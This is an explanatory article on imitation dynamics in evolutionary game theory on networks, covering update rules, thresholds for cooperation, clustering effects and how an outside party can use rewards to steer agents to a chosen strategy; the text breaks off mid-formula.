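# Steering networks of agents that copy their neighbours

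## How a network of copying agents works

Imitation dynamics on networks are mathematical models of how behaviour spreads through a population whose members copy one another. Each member, or agent, is linked to some of the others, called its neighbours. It plays a simple game with each neighbour, receives a payoff, and may then copy a neighbour's strategy. The models belong to evolutionary game theory, which studies populations where strategies that do well become more common, either because successful organisms leave more offspring, as in biology, or because people or machines imitate whoever is doing well. Engineers and economists also study how an outside party, such as a government or the operator of a platform, can move such a population to an outcome that party prefers.

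*Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) gives a compact version of the model. Every agent plays one of two strategies, the same one against all its neighbours. A two-by-two table, the payoff matrix, gives its earnings from each pairing, and the agent adds these up over its neighbours. Then one agent, picked at random, revises its strategy by a fixed update rule, and everyone plays again.

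### The three games

Call the two strategies cooperating and defecting. Four letters then describe any game of this kind.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R | S |
| **Agent defects** | T | P |

The entries are the agent's own payoffs. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) is what that cooperator receives. The ranking of the payoffs by size determines which game the agents are playing.

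| Game | R | S | T | P | Defining order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | T > R > P > S |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | R > T > P > S |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | T > R > S > P |

The prisoner's dilemma here is a donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. The four possible payoffs are therefore b − c, −c, b and 0. The table uses b = 3 and c = 1. An agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing.

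The numbers for the other two games come from a review by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), *Evolutionary game theory*. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination game. With the review's payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice once more than about 49% of an agent's partners do it. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Cooperating is the better choice only while fewer than about 19% of an agent's partners cooperate.

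Some theorems apply only to a stricter kind of coordination game than the stag hunt. Riehl and colleagues require that an agent earn more from a matching neighbour than from a non-matching one, whichever strategy the agent plays. The stag hunt above does not meet this requirement, because a defector earns 0.8 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a fellow defector.

### Four update rules

Under the copy-the-best rule, an agent adopts the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours. If both strategies tie for the highest earnings, the agent keeps its current one.

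The Fermi rule is softer. Agent i picks one neighbour j at random and copies it with a probability that depends on the gap between their payoffs π. In the form that Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give, the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)/K}}$$

where K measures noise. With K near zero the agent almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one. With K very large it tosses a coin.

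The death-birth rule comes from biology. A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. When the rule describes learning, an agent drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) define fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the game affects an agent's fitness compared with other factors.

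Under best response, an agent works out which strategy would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current choices, and plays that instead of copying a neighbour.

These rules can give different results in a network of only six agents. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the table. Agent F, who is about to update, defects and has two neighbours, G and H. H also defects and has no other neighbours. G cooperates and has three other neighbours, who all cooperate and are linked only to G. So G earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5, F earns 3 + 0 = 3, and H earns 0.

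| Rule | What F has to know | What F does next |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best | Strategies and payoffs of F, G and H | Cooperates |
| Fermi (K = 1), if F picks G | Its own payoff; G's strategy and payoff | Cooperates with probability 0.88 |
| Death-birth (w = 0.1) | Strategies and fitness of G and H | Cooperates with probability 0.61 |
| Best response | Its neighbours' strategies and its own payoff matrix | Defects |

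Under best response, F keeps defecting because it earns 3 by defecting against G and H and would earn 2 − 1 = 1 by cooperating. Under copy-the-best, F switches to cooperating because G earned 5. Cooperating works for G because G is among cooperators, but F is in a different position, and its payoff drops from 3 to 1. F still doesn't switch back, because G now earns 8 and remains the highest earner F can see. The population's total earnings rise from 14 to 18.

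Small changes to the set-up can also change what F does. Many models average an agent's payoffs over its neighbours instead of adding them. F's average (1.5) is higher than G's (1.25), so F keeps defecting even under copy-the-best. In some versions of death-birth, including the one in the review by Roca and colleagues, the agent's own strategy competes with those of its neighbours, which cuts F's chance of cooperating from 0.61 to 0.40.

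How an agent uses its own payoff is important in general. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts copying rules by the information they use. Death-birth ignores the agent's own payoff and uses those of all its neighbours. Pairwise comparison, which includes the Fermi rule, gives equal weight to the agent's own payoff and that of one neighbour. In the donation game with weak selection (small w), death-birth can favour cooperation, roughly when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k, but pairwise comparison never does.

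Researchers once mistook an effect of the update rule for a difference between games. Nowak and May reported in 1992 that placing agents on a lattice strongly promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often harms cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though that game favours cooperators more. Roca and colleagues traced the conflict to the update rules. Nowak and May had used copy-the-best, while Hauert and Doebeli had used a rule under which an agent picks a random neighbour and copies it only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the gap. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, on a lattice with eight neighbours per agent and R set to 1. Under the same rule, the two games gave similar results. The lattice helped cooperation up to a temptation T of about 1.7 with copy-the-best, but only up to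 about 1.15 with the other rule. They also note that the choice of rule generally does not change the outcome when every agent is linked to every other.

### Order of moves, and equilibrium

Agents may update one at a time or all at once. Simultaneous updating suits populations with a common clock, such as species that breed once a season. Szabó and Fáth consider one-at-a-time updating more realistic for many social systems, where people revise their choices independently.

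In a stag hunt between two linked agents, the order in which they move affects the outcome under best response but not under copy-the-best. One agent hunts stag and earns 0.01, while the other hunts hare and earns 0.8. If both play a best response at the same time, they swap actions forever. If they take turns, the first mover matches the second and neither changes again. Each then earns 1 if the hare hunter moved first, or 0.2 if the stag hunter did. Under copy-the-best, the stag hunter copies the hare hunter, which earns more, and both end up with 0.2.

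A network is in equilibrium when no agent would change strategy under its own update rule, so whether a state is an equilibrium depends on the rule. Once F has switched, the six-agent network is in equilibrium under copy-the-best, even though every cooperator could earn more by defecting. Under best response, the cooperators would switch until all six agents defected and earned nothing.

A population may never reach an equilibrium. Riehl and colleagues point out that networks of agents who copy the best earner are less likely to settle than networks of best-responders, even when all the agents are alike. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies populations that mix the two types. Finite mixed populations can fluctuate for ever, but the paper proves that the fluctuations in the share of agents playing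 each strategy shrink towards zero as the population grows. The theorem assumes that everyone plays against everyone, so it does not cover sparse networks.

Szabó and Fáth stress that imitation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is playing, whereas best response can. Once every agent in a population of pure copiers defects, they all keep defecting, however high the payoff from cooperation would be. For this reason, Riehl and colleagues assume that at least one agent already plays the desired strategy when they look for the smallest reward that gets the whole network to adopt it.

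### Copying success and copying prevalence

Under all three copying rules above, agents adopt what earned more. Agents can also copy what is common, regardless of what it earned. In the six-agent network, two of the three agents in F's neighbourhood (counting F) defect, so F would keep defecting if it copied the majority but switch to cooperating if it copied the top earner.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent is best-responding or following the crowd. In a coordination game, a best-responder adopts a strategy once the share of its partners using it passes a threshold, such as the 49% in the stag hunt. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi therefore call such agents conformists, although the agents calculate their own payoffs and copy nobody. Changing the payoffs distinguishes the two, because a reward for hunting stag lowers a best-responder's threshold but has no effect on an agent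 that simply follows the crowd.

Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, put both kinds of copying into one formula. Agent i picks a random neighbour j and copies it with probability

$$P = \alpha_i \times (\text{j's payoff advantage}) + (1-\alpha_i) \times (\text{share of i's neighbourhood playing j's strategy})$$

The payoff advantage is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and counts as zero if j earned no more than i. The weight α differs from agent to agent. In simulations, 1,000 agents with an average of four links each played a public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Members may contribute to a pool, which grows by some factor and is then shared equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. On a ring-shaped lattice, conformity raised cooperation because it reinforced clusters of cooperators that were already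 forming. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links, it lowered cooperation. A cooperating hub can earn a great deal and attract imitators when agents copy success, but when agents also weigh what is common, the hub can adopt the strategy of its poorly connected neighbours.

A laboratory experiment suggests that it also matters whether people look at others' earnings or only at their choices. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, first recorded which of these participants chose to look at. A month later they sorted 160 of them into groups of five by this habit and had each group play 20 rounds of a social dilemma. Both types of group began by cooperating about 35% of the time. Over the whole game, the groups that looked only at choices cooperated more, and earned more, than the groups that looked at earnings.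 This is probably because defectors in a social dilemma earn more than the cooperators beside them, so people who check earnings keep seeing a reason to defect.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only eight groups were made up of success-copiers. The others also did not only follow the majority. After defecting, they returned to cooperation about 35% of the time, regardless of how many cooperators they had just seen. Some of their advantage may come from that habit rather than from copying what was common.

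### The outside levers

An outside party has three levers on a system like this:

- It can change payoffs, by paying agents to play the desired strategy, on equal terms for all or only for selected ones.
- It can fix the behaviour of some agents, who then never update but whom others may still copy.
- It can change who observes whom, while leaving alone who plays with whom.

How well each lever works depends on what the agents copy. Paying a cooperator raises its earnings, which gives neighbours who copy high earners more reason to follow it. Neighbours who copy the most common action respond only after enough others have switched. A fixed cooperator that earns little adds one to the count of cooperators for agents who copy the most common action, but it gives agents who copy high earners a reason not to cooperate. The observation lever can also determine which kind of copying is possible.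 Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, added observation links between language-model agents that showed past actions but never payoffs, so an agent could see which actions were common but not who was earning most.

### Sensible steps, bad destination

The reason to intervene is that copying can lead a population to a bad outcome even when every agent acts sensibly for itself. For example, the prisoner's dilemma from the table can be played on a star, where a hub is linked to four neighbours who have no links to each other. If the hub defects and the others cooperate, the hub earns 12 and each of the others loses 1. When one of the four updates, it copies the hub, which earns far more than it does. Its payoff rises from −1 to 0, and a best-responder would have made the same move. Each switch also lowers the hub's payoff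 by 3. After all four have switched, every agent defects and earns 0, whereas full cooperation would have given the hub 8 and the others 2 each. Copying cannot restore cooperation because no cooperators are left to copy.

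## When local payoffs favour cooperation across a network

On the star, copying eliminated every cooperator because the defecting hub earned more than any of its neighbours. On other networks, cooperators whose neighbours are mostly cooperators can earn more than the defectors at the edge of their group. Agents that copy high earners then spread cooperation without outside control.

### Cooperators on a grid

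Nowak and May's 1992 simulations on a square grid are the classic example. In the version where each agent has eight neighbours, including diagonals, all agents add up their payoffs and then apply the copy-the-best rule simultaneously. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because both strategies earn nothing against a defector.

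A lone cooperator earns 0 while its neighbours earn T, so it switches at once. A 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors does better. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) gives the payoffs.

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 3 |
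| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3T |

No defector around the block earns more than 3T. The defector facing a side can see the side cooperator, who earns 5, but cannot see the centre. It switches to cooperation if 5 is more than 3T, so the block grows when T is below 5/3.

The corner cooperators earn less than that defector, but they do not switch as long as the centre, which they can also see, earns more than the defector. The centre earns 8 and the defector earns 3T, so the block neither grows nor shrinks when T is between 5/3 and 8/3, and it collapses above 8/3. A larger cluster with a straight edge also stops growing at T = 5/3, because a cooperator on the edge has five cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has three. This fits the limit of about 1.7 in the simulations by Roca and colleagues.

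### A threshold under weak selection

Nowak and May's agents always copy the best earner. Much of the later theory instead assumes weak selection, in which agents copy nearly at random and payoffs influence their choice only slightly. In the fitness formula 1 − w + w × payoff, w is then close to zero.

One reason for the assumption is that a single game is usually only one of many influences on whom an agent copies. Another is that it makes the mathematics manageable. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2022) notes that an exact calculation for N agents generally requires solving 2^N − 2 linear equations, which is about 10^30 equations for 100 agents.

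The death-birth condition for the donation game comes from Ohtsuki and colleagues, who studied large networks where every agent has k neighbours. Weak selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

When each agent has four neighbours, the benefit of a cooperative act has to be more than four times its cost for cooperation to be favoured. An outside party could push a population over this threshold by paying cooperators, which lowers their net cost.

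In this result, "selection favours cooperation" means only that a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, has a greater than 1/N chance of its strategy eventually taking over the population. The chance would be exactly 1/N if payoffs had no effect on copying.

Even when selection favours cooperation, the effect can be small. Suppose 100 agents have four neighbours each, with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, and each agent's payoff is averaged over its neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives a formula that gives a lone cooperator a 1.085% chance of taking over, compared with 1% under random copying, and a lone defector among cooperators a 0.915% chance. Selection therefore favours cooperation in this population, but a single cooperator still nearly always dies out.

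### Where the threshold comes from

Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores longer-range patterns. Allen and colleagues later used random walks to find an exact condition for when any network favours cooperation, and their argument also shows why the number of neighbours matters.

Under death-birth updating, an agent's neighbours compete to have it copy their strategy, so a cooperator competes with its neighbours' other neighbours, two steps away. Cooperation is favoured if cooperators earn more, on average, than agents two steps from them.

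**What they earn.** A cooperator pays c for certain and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates. A rival pays c only if it cooperates too, and it receives b from its own cooperating neighbours, who are three steps from the first cooperator. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the chances that an agent one, two or three random steps from a cooperator also cooperates. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, the condition is

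$$-c + b\,s_1 > -c\,s_2 + b\,s_3$$

**How alike agents are.** Under weak selection, these chances are almost the same as if agents copied their neighbours at random. Each agent would then have got its strategy from a random neighbour, which got it from a random neighbour of its own, and so on. Tracing a strategy back this way gives a random walk. Once the walks from two agents meet, both agents got their strategy from the same source, so they play the same one. The longer the walks take to meet, the more time the two agents spend playing different strategies.

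Let tₙ be the average number of moves that two walkers need to meet if they start at opposite ends of an n-step random walk and only one of them moves at a time. The condition becomes

$$b\,(t_3 - t_1) > c\,t_2$$

**The meeting times.** On a network where everyone has k neighbours, two walkers who start together and then separate take N moves on average to meet again. The first move puts them one step apart, so t₁ = N − 1. The next move puts them at the ends of a two-step walk, so t₂ = N − 2. With probability 1/k, that two-step walk has ended where it began and the walkers have met. To find t₃, the walkers have to move on even in that case, which costs them another N moves on average. So t₃ = t₂ − 1 + N/k = N + N/k − 3. Putting these values into the condition gives

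$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}$$

When N is very large, the right-hand side is simply k.

| Neighbours (k) | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 1,000 | Threshold, very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 | 4 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 | 10 |
| 20 | 32.67 | 20.79 | 20 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.39 | 40 |
| 50 | None | 55.44 | 50 |

With 100 agents that each have 50 neighbours, t₃ equals t₁. A rival's neighbours are then as likely to cooperate as the cooperator's own, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

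The fraction 1/k is also the chance that a neighbour an agent picks at random would pick the agent in return. Allen and colleagues show that cooperation does best when this chance is high. If every agent interacts far more with one partner than with anyone else, the threshold falls towards 1, and almost any cooperation that produces a net benefit can spread.

The threshold can also depend on the starting arrangement. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that placing a second cooperator next to the first can lower the threshold in a small network, although adding more cooperators sometimes raises it. In large networks the threshold is close to k for every arrangement.

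Allen and colleagues' formula assumes weak selection, but it was still accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5%. Copy-the-best departs much further from weak selection. If agents follow that rule and play the donation game on Nowak and May's grid, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster earns 5b − 8c and the defector opposite earns 3b. The cluster therefore grows if b/c is above 4, whereas the weak-selection threshold for eight neighbours is 8. The thresholds also assume different starting conditions, since the first applies to a cluster that already exists and the second to a single cooperator.

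### Why the copying rule matters

The threshold of k depends on the death-birth rule. Under the birth-death rule, the model first picks an agent from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness, and then a random neighbour copies that agent's strategy. Chen and colleagues proved that selection never favours cooperation under this rule, whatever the starting arrangement.

The reason is that a cooperator now competes with its immediate neighbours, who are the agents it helps. On a network with equal numbers of neighbours, the condition changes to

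$$b\,(t_2 - t_1) > c\,t_1$$

Since t₂ is one less than t₁, the left-hand side is negative and the condition cannot hold. Pairwise comparison fails for the same reason, because each agent compares itself with a neighbour.

In an intermediate version of death-birth, an agent may keep its own strategy. Cooperators then compete partly with agents two steps away and partly with their neighbours, and the threshold rises to k + 2.

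Pair approximation puts the three rules side by side. In a large population without network structure, a cooperator earns c less than a defector. On a network, local competition adds a correction to the cooperator's relative payoff, and cooperation spreads if the correction is greater than c. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, lists the general formulas, which give these results for the donation game:

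| Rule | Correction for cooperators | With k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 | Greater than c if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (kb − (k+2)c) / ((k+1)(k−2)) | 1.4 | b/c > k |
| May keep own strategy | (kb − (k+6)c) / ((k+3)(k−2)) | 0.71 | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | −2c / (k−2) | −1 | Never |

With these payoffs, the same network favours cooperation under the first rule and defection under the other two.

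In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) studied networks where every agent's ties have the same total strength, and let payoffs affect either who reproduces or who dies. Cooperation could succeed when the first agent was chosen at random and payoffs affected only the second choice, among that agent's neighbours. It never succeeded when payoffs affected the first choice, from the whole population. Both results held whether death or birth came first. A laboratory test of b/c > k therefore also tests how people copy.

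### Seeing only some neighbours

Wang and colleagues studied agents who see only a random few of their neighbours each time they update. They also varied how much weight an agent gives to its own strategy and payoff.

If agents ignore their own payoffs, the threshold for cooperation doesn't depend on how many neighbours they see, as long as they see at least two. With 100 agents and six neighbours each, the threshold is 6.68 whether an agent sees two neighbours or all six. An agent that sees only one neighbour can't compare neighbours' payoffs, so it copies at random.

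The number does matter when an agent gives its own strategy the same weight as that of each neighbour it sees. For the same network, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives these thresholds:

| Neighbours seen | Threshold, own payoff ignored | Threshold, own payoff counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random copying) | None (never favours cooperation) |
| 2 | 6.68 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 13.0 |
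| 6 | 6.68 | 9.1 |

When an agent counts its own payoff, it competes with its neighbours, which hurts cooperation. This effect weakens as the agent sees more neighbours. For example, an agent that sees six neighbours gives its own strategy only one-seventh of the total weight.

### Networks with hubs

So far every agent has had the same number of neighbours, but many real networks have hubs. Santos and Pacheco argued in 2005 that hubs promote cooperation. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* summarises their finding that uneven networks greatly improved the survival of cooperation under strong selection, where payoffs alone determine fitness.

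For example, suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1. The hub earns 75 if it defects and 25 if it cooperates. Either way it earns more than a neighbour with four links, who can earn at most 12, so the neighbours tend to copy it. As they do, a defecting hub's payoff falls towards 0, while a cooperating hub's rises towards 100. If the two kinds of hub are linked, the defecting hub eventually has a reason to copy the cooperating one.

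This mechanism requires agents to add up their payoffs, since the hub's advantage comes from playing so many games. It also requires payoffs to strongly affect copying. Allen and colleagues found that under weak selection with averaged payoffs, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation on a star. Every step of a random walk on a star goes from the hub to an outer agent or back, so one step and three steps lead to the same places, and t₁ equals t₃.

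*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) suggested replacing k with the average number of neighbours for networks that are only mildly uneven. Allen and colleagues then calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 29% of them, selection could not favour cooperation, however large the benefit. In the rest, the threshold was higher than the average number of neighbours, so the average underestimates it.

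The threshold depends heavily on how hubs connect to the rest of the network. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers it from infinity to 2.5. If many large stars have all their hubs linked to one another, it approaches 1.5, even though the average agent has two neighbours. Meng and Masuda found that removing even a single link lowered the threshold in most cases, while adding one tended to raise it.

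Hubs also harm cooperation less if they spend little time with each neighbour. Allen and colleagues (2019) gave every agent the same total amount of time to divide among its neighbours. One network of 30 agents averaged 5.6 neighbours per agent, but it affected cooperation as if each agent had only about 2.5. Most agents in such a network spend their time with a few partners, and these close ties support cooperation despite the hubs.

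### Same number of neighbours, different outcomes

Under weak selection and the death-birth rule, any two networks with the same N and k have the same threshold, but this is not true under copy-the-best. Segovia-Martin compared Nowak and May's grid with a random network, each with 10,000 agents and eight neighbours per agent. Half of the agents cooperated at the start, and Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each for every value of T.

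| Temptation (T) | Cooperators on the grid | Cooperators on the random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | High | About 92% |
| 1.45 | High | 19% |
| 1.60 | 43% | About 0.1% |
| 1.65 | 21% | About 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | About 0.1% |

When the temptation T is high, the few surviving cooperators are in specific shapes, which the paper calls topological traps. On the grid, when T is above 5/3, they are all in solid rectangles at least three agents wide. On the random network, they are mostly in stars, such as a cooperating hub whose eight neighbours all cooperate. That hub earns 8 and all its neighbours can see it, so an isolated star like this lasts as long as T is below 8. In both shapes, at least one cooperator has only cooperators as neighbours, and the others keep copying it.

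These shapes are stable but rarely form. At T = 1.67, an average of about two of the grid's 10,000 agents were still cooperating. Since the smallest surviving block has nine members, at least three-quarters of the runs must have ended with no block. Cooperation drops before T reaches 5/3, while solid blocks can still grow, because the smaller and less regular clusters that start most of the growth have already stalled. Stray cooperators make this worse by raising the payoffs of defectors next to an incomplete cluster.

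Some of the drop just below 5/3 may come from the time limit, since many clusters on the grid were still growing after 100 rounds. The random-network results also come from a single network. But the payoff calculations don't depend on the time limit or the use of a single network, and they show that cooperation can be stable in a population but very unlikely to arise there by chance.

### Games played in groups

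Many social dilemmas involve groups, such as a team sharing the work on a project. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) used approximations to study such games under death-birth updating. They found that, for a large class of these games, networks promote cooperation more than unstructured populations do.

In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that whether local payoffs favour cooperation depends on where agents look for someone to copy. In their model, every agent belongs to several groups of equal size. To update, it picks some of its groups at random, looks at a few members of each, and copies one of them with probability proportional to fitness. Under weak selection, the effect of this copying rule on cooperation depends only on "information diversity", the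 probability that two randomly picked members, out of those the agent looked at, come from different groups.

The effect is easiest to see in the public goods game. The table shows the results of their formula for agents who each belong to six groups of four. The multiplier is the factor by which the pool grows.

| Groups sampled | Members seen per group | Information diversity | Multiplier above which selection favours cooperation |
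|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |

With a multiplier of 4 in a group of four, each contributor gets back all they put in, so the dilemma disappears. The network therefore does not help cooperation among agents who look at only one group. Looking at just two agents is enough for the best result, provided they come from different groups. In groups of two, the model reduces to an ordinary network and gives the familiar condition b/c > k.

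In a group version of the snowdrift game, Lin and colleagues found that the threshold for cooperation was higher on a network than in an unstructured population when agents sampled narrowly (low information diversity), but lower when they sampled more widely. Greater diversity also helped cooperation in simulations on uneven networks, including one based on membership of US Senate committees.

Lin and colleagues found that cooperation suffers if agents also consider their own payoffs, as it does in two-player games. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for group games on networks where an agent's neighbours are rarely linked to each other. There, cooperation did better when agents relied more on their own payoffs and looked at fewer neighbours.

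The difference probably comes from who is in each group. In Lin and colleagues' model, agents play only with those they might copy. In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent hosts a game for all its neighbours, so a cooperator also contributes to games with agents two steps away. Under death-birth updating it competes with those agents, so its contributions directly help its rivals.

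## Paying agents to settle on a chosen strategy in a coordination game

In a coordination game, agents gain by choosing the same strategy, as two firms do when they use the same technical standard. Neither firm could earn more by switching alone, whereas a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma could always earn more by defecting. But a population can still get stuck on the worse of two standards, or on a mix of both. An outside party that wants everyone on one standard can pay agents to use it. Riehl and colleagues worked out how little it has to pay when the agents copy the best earner they can see.

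### Five agents in a line

Five agents each choose between strategies A and B, and the outside party wants them to choose A. The agents stand in a line, and each plays with the agents next to it. A match pays both players 1, and a mismatch pays nothing.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A | A | B | B | B |
| Payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under copy-the-best, no agent switches strategy. Agent 3 sees agent 2 earning 1 with A and agent 4 earning 2 with B, so it keeps playing B. Agent 2 sees both strategies earning 1, and it keeps playing A because the two are tied.

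**A uniform reward.** Suppose the outside party adds a reward r to every game in which an agent plays A. Agent 2 plays two games, so it earns 1 + 2r. Agent 3 copies it if this is more than the 2 that agent 4 earns, so r has to exceed 0.5. Once agent 3 switches, it also earns 1 + 2r, while agent 4 loses a matching neighbour and earns only 1. Agent 4 therefore switches, and then agent 5 does. The line has four links, and both players on each link collect the reward, so the outside party pays just over 4 per round once everyone plays A.

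**Targeted rewards.** The outside party could instead pay only agent 2 at first. Raising its earnings from 1 to just above 2 costs just over 1. Agent 3 then switches, but the spread stops there because agents 3, 4 and 5 each earn 1, which leaves agent 4 with a tie. A very small payment to agent 3 breaks the tie. Agent 4 switches, and agent 5, which now earns nothing, follows without further payment. The total cost is still just over 1. Agent 2 gets the same rate as under the uniform reward, a little over 0.5 per game, so the saving comes entirely from not paying the others.

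The payments can stop once everyone plays A, since no B-player is left to copy.

A small payment can greatly increase the agents' total earnings in such a network. Suppose a match on A pays 2, while a match on B still pays 1. The line is stuck as before, because agents 2 and 4 both earn 2 and agent 3 sees a tie. The five agents earn 8 in total, but they would earn 16 if they all played A. Any reward to agent 2, however small, is enough to get all five playing A.

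The same method also works when the chosen strategy is worse for the agents. If a match on B pays 2 and a match on A pays 1, a uniform reward of just over 1.5 per game moves everyone to A. They then earn a total of 8, excluding the reward, instead of the 16 they could have earned on B. They stay on A after the payments stop.

### When a reward has one predictable result

The effect of a reward is easy to follow on a line. In a large network, a reward might make some agents leave A, or its effect might depend on which agents update first. Riehl and colleagues identify a property that rules out both problems. A network is A-coordinating if any agent who would choose A in some state would still choose it if some of the B-players were playing A instead.

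Suppose that an A-coordinating network is in equilibrium when the outside party starts to reward A.

**No agent switches away from A.** If any did, consider the first to do so. Every earlier switch was from B to A, so this agent faces all the A-players it faced when it was last content with A, and possibly more. By definition, it still chooses A, which contradicts its leaving. Each agent therefore switches at most once, and a network of n agents settles after at most n switches.

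**The order of updates does not affect the final equilibrium**, as long as every agent keeps getting turns. Suppose some agents switch to A under order X but never under order Y. Take the one that switches earliest under X. Every agent that switched before it under X also switches at some point under Y. Once they have all done so, this agent faces at least as many A-players as it did when it switched under X, so it switches at its next turn, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

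Networks of agents who copy the best earner are A-coordinating if every agent, whichever strategy it plays, earns more from a matching neighbour than from a non-matching one. When some B-players switch to A, the remaining B-players have no more matching neighbours than before, so none of them earns more. The existing A-players have no fewer matching neighbours, so none of them earns less. Therefore, if the best earner an agent could see was an A-player, the best earner is still an A-player.

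With cooperation as strategy A, this matching condition requires R > S and P > T. The prisoner's dilemma meets the first requirement but fails the second, because a defector earns most from cooperators. New cooperators can therefore make defection look more attractive, so rewarding cooperation can backfire. In the six-agent network described at the start, F copied the cooperator G because G earned 5 and the defector H earned nothing. If H had two more neighbours who both defected, H would still earn nothing and F would still copy G. But if those two neighbours began to cooperate, H would earn 6 and F would keep defecting.

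Whether a network is A-coordinating depends on the update rule as well as the game. The stag hunt fails the matching condition for copiers, but best-responders need much less. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, give their condition as

$$R - T - S + P > 0$$

The left-hand side is how much an agent's payoff from A rises relative to its payoff from B each time a neighbour switches from B to A. In the stag hunt it is 1 − 0.8 − 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.39, so a network of best-responders is A-coordinating in that game, even though a network of copiers may not be.

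### The smallest uniform reward

The search for the smallest uniform reward is easy because only a limited number of values can be the answer. A reward changes the outcome when it lifts the earnings of an A-player above those of a B-player, in full view of an agent who is choosing between them. Since an agent collects the reward in every game, the tipping point is

$$r = \frac{\text{B-player's payoff} - \text{A-player's payoff}}{\text{A-player's number of neighbours}}$$

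Each agent has only a few possible payoffs, depending on how many of its neighbours have switched. The outside party can therefore list every possible tipping point, and Riehl and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient reward is always on the list. For the five agents in a line, where matching a neighbour on either strategy is worth 1, the list is 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

A binary search then finds the right value. The outside party sorts the list and simulates the network with a reward just above the middle value. If everyone ends up playing A, the right value is that one or a lower one; otherwise it is higher. Each trial halves the list, so a million candidates take about 20 trials. On the line, a reward just above 0.5 succeeds and one just above 0 fails, so the search ends after two trials.

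Both results about A-coordinating networks are necessary here. Agents never leave A, so a larger reward never converts fewer agents than a smaller one, which makes it safe to discard half the list. The order of updates does not matter, so one simulated run is enough to test a reward.

### Choosing whom to pay

When the outside party can pay each agent a different amount, it has to decide whom to pay, how much and in what order. In a network of copiers, the only agents worth paying are A-players who have at least one neighbour playing B. The payment works by making them look successful. For such an agent i, the payment has to exceed

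$$r_i = \min_j \, \max_k \, u_k - u_i$$

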